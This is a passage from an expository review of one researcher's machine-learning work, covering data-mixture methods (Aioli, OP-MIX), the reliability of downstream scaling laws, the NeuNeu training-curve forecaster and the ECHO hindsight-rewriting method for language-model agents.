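where pⱼ is the share of source j and Aᵢⱼ measures how much training on source j helps with source i. The fourth uses a similar formula with an exponential, for the run as a whole.

Both formulas were accurate. With the best-fitting values of A, they explained about 95% and 99% of the variation in loss. But the methods used poor values of A. One called DoReMi, for example, sets Aᵢⱼ to zero whenever i and j differ, so it ignores how training on one source can lower the loss on another. Methods whose values were closer to the best-fitting ones tended to do better, although this closeness explained only about half of the variation in their results.

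The authors' own method, Aioli, estimates A while the model trains. At the start of each round, the model trains in short bursts, each dominated by one source, and the software records how the loss on every source changes. It solves for A from these changes and then updates the shares:

new pⱼ ∝ old pⱼ × exp(η Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ),

where η controls the size of the update. A source gains share if training on it reduces the losses by a lot in total. Suppose that two sources start at 50% each, their totals are 0.3 and 0.1, and η is 1. The new shares are then about 55% and 45%.

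Chen and colleagues tested the methods on six collections of two to seven sources each, using models with 160 million weights. In the table, a positive number means that a method gave higher (worse) perplexity than equal shares did.

| Method | Extra training runs | Collections where it beat equal shares | Worst result against equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 10 | 4 of 6 | +0.49 |
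| Data Mixing Laws | 10 | 4 of 6 | +1.64 |
| Skill-It | One per source | 5 of 6 | +0.55 |
| DoReMi | 2 | 3 of 6 | +6.90 |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 of 6 | +1.84 |
| Aioli | 0 | 6 of 6 | −0.20 |

Aioli's advantage is its reliability. It lowered perplexity by only 0.27 points on average, or roughly 1%. Skill-It averaged 0.24 points and did better than Aioli on three of the six collections, but it needed extra runs and failed badly on one collection. Aioli also takes some extra computation, because it has to measure the loss on every source repeatedly.

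In a second experiment, with a tighter budget, the other methods could use only shortened runs to choose a mixture. When Aioli then adjusted their mixtures during the full run, perplexity improved in 28 of 30 cases. The median gain was about 0.4 points, and the average was 1.2, largely because a few starting mixtures were very poor. Gains in perplexity may not carry over to downstream tasks, a problem Hu studied in 2025 in work on scaling laws.

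### OP-MIX, step by step

Aioli assumes that the list of sources stays the same throughout training, but developers keep adding new ones. In the 2026 paper on data mixtures, Hu and colleagues list Aioli among the methods that cannot take in new sources and present one that can, OP-MIX (for "on-policy mix").

It relies on LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that are cheap to train because the main model stays fixed. When new sources arrive, OP-MIX works as follows:

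1. Train one adapter on each new source and one on the old mixture, all starting from the current model.
2. Combine the adapters in different proportions. Adding 0.7 of the old adapter to 0.3 of a new one, for example, imitates a model trained on a 70/30 mixture. Measure the loss of each combination, which requires no further training.
3. Fit a formula to these measurements that predicts the loss for any proportions. This gives a smooth loss surface.
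4. Find the proportions with the lowest predicted average loss, with a penalty for moving too far from a mixture chosen in advance.
5. Convert the proportions into a full mixture and train the main model on it.

The adapters serve only to make the prediction. Merging them into the model instead of training it on the new mixture gave significantly worse results.

The conversion in step 5 keeps the old sources in the same ratio to one another. If α_old is the weight of the old mixture, then

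new share of an old source = α_old × its old share,

and each new source gets its own weight directly. Take an old mixture of 60% web text and 40% code. If the old mixture gets a weight of 0.7 and a new source of scientific papers gets 0.3, the result is

- web text: 0.7 × 60% = 42%
- code: 0.7 × 40% = 28%
- scientific papers: 30%.

Adding one new source means searching for a single number, regardless of how many old sources there are. The idea comes from *Olmix* (2026), whose first author was Mayee Chen. In that paper, reusing old ratios over five updates matched a full recalculation with 74% less compute. Reusing ratios also makes OP-MIX somewhat less flexible. If the scientific papers made part of the code unnecessary, OP-MIX could not reduce the code without also reducing the web text.

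OP-MIX can go wrong in two ways: combining adapters may not match training on a real mixture, and an adapter may not match full training. Hu and colleagues call the largest such errors ε_merge and ε_LoRA. For one new source, they prove that the chosen mixture is worse than the best one by at most

2(ε_merge + ε_LoRA),

counting the penalty in step 4 as part of the loss. The factor of 2 is there because the prediction may be too low for the chosen mixture and too high for the best one. The proof doesn't say how large the errors are, so the authors also searched for the best mixtures directly. OP-MIX's loss was 0.9% above the best on average. A fixed rule of using 10% old data was 2.9% above it.

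### Results across three stages of training

In pretraining runs with models of up to 530 million weights, OP-MIX improved average perplexity by 6.3% compared with no mixing. It matched MergeMix with up to 14% less compute. MergeMix is a similar method that fully trains a model on each source instead of training an adapter.

The paper is inconsistent about what "no mixing" means, which affects how impressive the 6.3% is. The main text defines it as sampling sources in proportion to their size, while a figure caption describes uniform sampling across sources. If the main text is right, the baseline was at a disadvantage, because the average perplexity counts all sources equally. Uniform sampling, which was hard to beat in the Aioli experiments, would have been a stronger baseline.

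In the midtraining experiments, models of the same sizes were trained on five new data sources, one after another. Training on only the newest source made the models forget much of what they had learned from earlier ones. OP-MIX performed nearly as well as retraining on everything after each addition, with up to 66% less compute. The experiment was repeated with five orderings, so that each source appeared once in every position.

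The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 7 billion weights and learned tool use, science questions and medical questions in turn. OP-MIX with ordinary fine-tuning reached an average accuracy of 60.0%. Self-distillation, in which the model repeatedly generates answers and learns from them, reached 60.2%, but OP-MIX used 95% less computing. Combining the two gave 61.9%, so they seem to help in partly different ways.

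No one has yet shown that OP-MIX works for pretraining or midtraining above 530 million weights, or for instruction tuning above 7 billion. The OP-MIX paper leaves open whether the method works for models of 70 billion weights or more, how well combined adapters predict the loss with 10 or 100 sources, and whether the method suits reinforcement learning.

Hu and coauthors conclude more broadly that training is "a single continuous process of learning from data" and that its phases are artificial divisions. The same procedure chose good mixtures in all three phases, which gives this view some support. The procedure didn't cover all of pretraining, though, because the first 20% of the tokens went to a warm-up without any choice of mixture, to produce a model that the adapters could start from. Learning rates and training objectives also change between phases, and Hu and coauthors suggest that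 these might be unified in a similar way, but they haven't tested this.

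## Predicting training results and learning from failed attempts, 2025–2026

Aioli and OP-MIX both look for the data mixture with the lowest loss, but a lower loss is useful only if it also improves results on downstream tasks. In 2025 Hu and two NYU colleagues tested how well loss predicts task results and found that the usual formula works for well under half of the tasks they examined. In 2026 Hu and coauthors replaced the formula with a neural network that learns from past training runs.

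### From loss to task results

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. The most common one gives the validation loss L of a model with N weights after training on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. If α is 0.3, multiplying the number of weights by ten halves the middle term. A developer can estimate E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to a few small models, then use it to estimate the loss of an expensive one before training it.

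Accuracy on a task is harder to predict than loss. The loss is an average over all tokens, while a task may depend on only a few of them. Accuracy also has thresholds. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the right answer can rise steadily from 10% to 30% without changing the score, as long as a wrong answer is still more probable. Long answers magnify small improvements. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time will get ten in a row right 11% of the time, but this rises to 35% at 90% per token and 60% at 95%. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones have it. Larger models do worse on some tasks, which is known as inverse scaling.

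Several groups had nevertheless reported a simple relation between loss and accuracy:

accuracy = a · exp(cL) + b.

If this holds, accuracy plotted against exp(cL) is a straight line, and one can extend the line to models that nobody has trained yet.

### A second look at 46 tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tested this on results that Samir Gadre and coauthors had published in 2024. Nicholas Lourie and Hu contributed equally. They trained no new models. They sorted Gadre's 46 tasks by how accuracy changed as the loss fell, and called a task predictable if its results lay close to a straight line after a transformation like the one above. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this condition. The other 28 fell into five groups:

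- inverse: accuracy went down
- nonmonotonic: accuracy changed direction along the way
- noisy: accuracy improved, but with a lot of scatter
- trendless: there was no clear relation
- breakthrough: accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, with a sudden rise that is hard to foresee from the flat part.

Models may still have improved on the tasks outside the 39%. The percentage also depends on how close a fit must be to count as close, and the paper gives no numerical cut-off.

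The trend on a single task can depend on details of the set-up, such as the text used to measure the loss. Gadre's group had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a more varied collection. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, both sets of models follow the same curve when their loss is measured on C4. When it is measured on computer code, C4 looks like the better training text. On CoQA, which consists of questions asked in conversation, RedPajama looks better by the loss on C4 and worse by the loss on code. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code, so a model trained on it can have a low loss on code without being any better at conversation.

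Lourie and colleagues also compared Gadre's results with those of Ian Magnusson and coauthors, who had tested other models on ten of the same tasks. To put both sets of results on the same axis, they measured the loss of 200 of Magnusson's checkpoints on C4. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean line in Magnusson's. One difference was that Gadre's version offered fewer answer choices. Lourie's team excluded one of the ten tasks because Gadre's testing software contained wrong answers for it.

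BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in Magnusson's results, but only because those models covered a narrow range of losses. The trend appeared in Gadre's results, which covered a wider range. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might likewise look regular with more or larger models. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call downstream scaling laws unreliable "under current practice". They advise researchers to check that a law holds in their own set-up before relying on it.

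Better tuning does help predict the loss itself. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which Hu did not co-author, Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights. When they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) at each size, no law was visible. With 256 combinations, the law accurately predicted the loss of larger models. Small models are harder to tune. Only 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

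They argue that laws for downstream tasks also have this tuning problem and add to it. They also rely on another group's finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss. This finding is compatible with the 39% result because it implies that two such models with equal losses will get similar scores, but it doesn't predict the score at a loss that no model has reached.

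### NeuNeu

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, gave up on finding the right formula. Lourie and Cho were coauthors again. Their network, NeuNeu, predicts how accuracy will develop during a run after training on the records of other runs. They compared it mainly with the logistic scaling law, an S-shaped curve that one can write as

accuracy = b + a / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀))).

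Here b is the accuracy of a very poor model, a + b is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k sets the steepness. The curve can describe a breakthrough, but because it always rises as the loss falls, it cannot describe a task on which models get worse, or get worse before they get better.

NeuNeu takes three kinds of input:

- the model's accuracy on the task at earlier checkpoints
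- the amount of compute between those checkpoints, and from the last one to the point of interest
- the probabilities that the model gives to the individual tokens of a held-out text.

In the paper's example, a model scores 0.5 and then 0.6, and the task is to predict its score after five more units of compute. If the two checkpoints were one unit apart, extending a straight line through the scores would give an impossible 1.1. NeuNeu has learned from other training runs how such scores tend to continue, such as how soon they level off.

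NeuNeu uses token probabilities because models with the same average loss may have very different abilities. For example, a model with a loss of 1 on every token has the same average as a model with a loss of 0 on half of the tokens and 2 on the rest. One part of NeuNeu summarizes the token-level losses, and a transformer combines the summary with the accuracy history.

The network predicts a set of quantiles rather than a single number. The 90% quantile, for example, is a value that the true accuracy should fall below nine times out of ten. To teach the network this quantile, training penalizes it nine times as much when the true accuracy is above the prediction as when it is below by the same amount. The distance between the 10% and 90% quantiles shows how uncertain the forecast is.

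Hu and colleagues used 144 public training runs and 66 tasks, and gave NeuNeu the first 20% of each run it had to forecast. In the October 2026 version of the paper, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the logistic law. NeuNeu did slightly better on 13 tasks held out of its training than on the others, and it did better than logistic curves fitted to those 13 tasks. It also worked for models more than ten times as large as any in its training data, and for OLMo-Hybrid, which isn't a pure transformer.

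Developers often need to know which of two training runs will end up better. NeuNeu predicted this correctly 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic law and 50% for guessing. Its uncertainty estimates were close to correct, with 77.6% of the true accuracies falling between its 10% and 90% quantiles, compared with the ideal 80%.

The token-level losses accounted for only about 10% of NeuNeu's reduction in error, although the paper's title and much of its argument concern what averaging the loss conceals. A version with only the accuracy history achieved the other 90%, with an error of about 2.15 points, and adding the average loss to that version brought no further improvement. Because this version both drops the formula and uses the run's own past accuracies, the result doesn't show how well a simpler method would do with the same history.

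NeuNeu has only been tested on tasks where the model chooses among given answers, and Hu and colleagues note that tasks where the model writes its own answers may behave differently. The training records are limited to what others have made public. The quantiles have no coverage guarantee, so coverage could be worse for a new kind of run. NeuNeu also needs the start of a run, so a developer has to train the model through that part before getting a forecast.

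### Other forecasters in autumn 2026

Two later papers on the same problem came from researchers who hadn't worked on NeuNeu. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) used TabPFN, a ready-made network for tables of numbers. It takes rows that describe past runs and fills in the missing result for a new one, with no further training. From records of smaller models, it predicted the accuracy of models with 750 million to 1 billion weights on ten tasks. Its errors on individual tasks averaged about 1.9 points, close to NeuNeu's figure, though the runs and tasks were different. TabPFN didn't need records from the start of the new run, but it needed records of smaller models trained on the same data.

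Li and Liu also forecast a run that was still going on, which is harder to get right by chance. On 25 August 2026 they froze a prediction for a public model with 535 billion weights, whose training was 3.84% complete. Over the next 14 checkpoints, to about 15% of the run, their predicted loss was off by 0.022 on average, compared with 0.058 for the project's own scaling law. Most of this improvement came from the first few measurements of the run, which the scaling law didn't use. Without them, TabPFN's error was 0.079, worse than the scaling law's. NeuNeu's ablation also suggests that the beginning of a run is a very good guide to the rest of it.

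In November, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, adopted NeuNeu's 20% set-up for a benchmark of 682 runs. They gave 11 large language models the start of each curve along with the settings, a description and parts of the code, and had them predict the rest. The score is

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error of repeating the last value),

so a perfect forecast scores 1 and one that is no better than repeating the last value scores 0. The table shows the results for loss curves. LC-PFN is a network that extends a curve without any information about the experiment.

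| Forecaster | Skill on pretraining runs | Skill on fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| NeuNeu, without token-level losses | 0.35 | 0.15 |

NeuNeu was at a disadvantage in this comparison because Hu and colleagues built it to forecast accuracy, not loss. Still, the result suggests that it won't transfer to other measurements without retraining. On pretraining runs, the language models had little advantage over LC-PFN, even when given the settings and the code. Their advantage was much larger on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, where Claude Opus 5 reached 0.43 and the best curve fitter reached 0.13.

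When Zhao and colleagues added the full curves of three related runs to the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves fell by 39%. They also replayed ten groups of pretraining runs, continuing only the run in each group that the model predicted would finish best. The chosen runs were nearly as good as the best ones, and this method took 33.5% to 42.6% less training than continuing the runs that were ahead at the 20% mark. No forecaster in the study reliably identified runs that would later fail.

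### ECHO and the Microsoft internship

From May to August 2025, Hu was an intern at Microsoft Semantic Machines. According to Hu's résumé from that spring, the planned topic was how agents develop ways of communicating with one another. The paper that came out of the internship, *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025), is instead about how an agent can learn from its failures. It presents ECHO, a method for agents that use a language model to decide what to do. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent improves only because notes from earlier attempts are added to its prompt.

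The method builds on hindsight experience replay, a technique from reinforcement learning. If an agent tries to reach one place and ends up in another, the training software relabels the attempt as a successful example of reaching the second place. ECHO goes further by having the language model rewrite the attempt itself:

1. The model summarises what happened.
2. It lists goals that the agent could have achieved with what it came across.
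3. It writes a short plan for each of these goals.
4. If the memory already holds a plan for the same goal, the software keeps the shorter one.

The paper's pseudocode saves a plan only when an older one exists, so it would never store a first plan, but the intended rule is clear from the text.

In one example, the agent failed to pick up a grey key. With Reflexion, an earlier method, the model wrote itself general advice about moving efficiently and being next to an object before picking it up. Agent Workflow Memory, which records only successes, stored nothing. With ECHO, the model wrote a three-step plan for fetching a grey star that the agent had passed. The plan didn't help with the key, but it would save time if someone later asked for the star.

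The researchers tested this in ten small grid worlds, each with four rooms and four objects. In each world, the agent received 16 requests in sequence, with up to 64 steps for each. Everything returned to its starting place between requests. All experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than that of ReAct, a basic agent without such a memory, and 42% higher than that of the next best method. ECHO's rule of keeping the shorter plan explains little of this improvement, since adding the rule to Agent Workflow Memory helped only slightly.

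A plan for a goal the agent never reached could easily be wrong. To check, Hu and colleagues gave the agent 40 of the rewritten plans from the grid worlds, and it reached the goal with 34. In four of the six failures, the agent had departed from the plan. The other two plans contained impossible steps.

ECHO did less well on a simulated office task, in which the agent answers questions by finding out which colleagues have the information and messaging them. Across 248 questions in five organisations, ECHO was more accurate than ReAct but 4.6% behind Reflexion, the most accurate method. ECHO sent about 1.6 fewer messages per question than ReAct, and Agent Workflow Memory also saved messages. No method was best in every organisation.

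The grid world suits ECHO particularly well. An agent there gets 16 requests for four objects, about four per object, so it gains a lot by remembering where things are. Knowing who has one piece of information in an office may be less useful for the next question. Hu and his coauthors recommend ECHO mainly where success is rare and the basic agent does poorly. GPT-4o had trouble even moving around the grid, so a stronger model might gain less from ECHO.

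### Automating research

Hu's home page mentions a recent interest in "self-improving models and automating ML research" and links to the NeuNeu paper as relevant work. Searches of the home page and the wider web found no statement by Hu on AI risk, alignment or governance.

The link to NeuNeu makes sense because much of machine learning research is deciding which experiments to run. Hu and coauthors describe NeuNeu as an early step toward "foundation models of training dynamics", general models that could simulate a training run by predicting a model's next state from its current state and an action. Researchers could use such a simulator to test hyperparameters, architectures and data mixtures without doing real training runs. Hu and coauthors also count the 2023 work with hidden Markov models as a step in this direction.

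NeuNeu is still far from this, because the only action it can represent is adding more compute. It can't predict what would happen if someone changed the learning rate halfway through training, and it can't replace the measurements that Hu and colleagues use in OP-MIX.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the effect of a code change, a task closer to simulating training. They trained 72 small models, half of them with a change that froze the model's token representations after the first 20% of the run, so the early curves gave no hint of it. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both picked the better run in all 36 pairs. This was not hard, because freezing part of a model can be expected to hurt it. GPT-5.6 Sol also came close on the size of the effect, predicting that loss would increase by 0.098 when it actually increased by 0.116.
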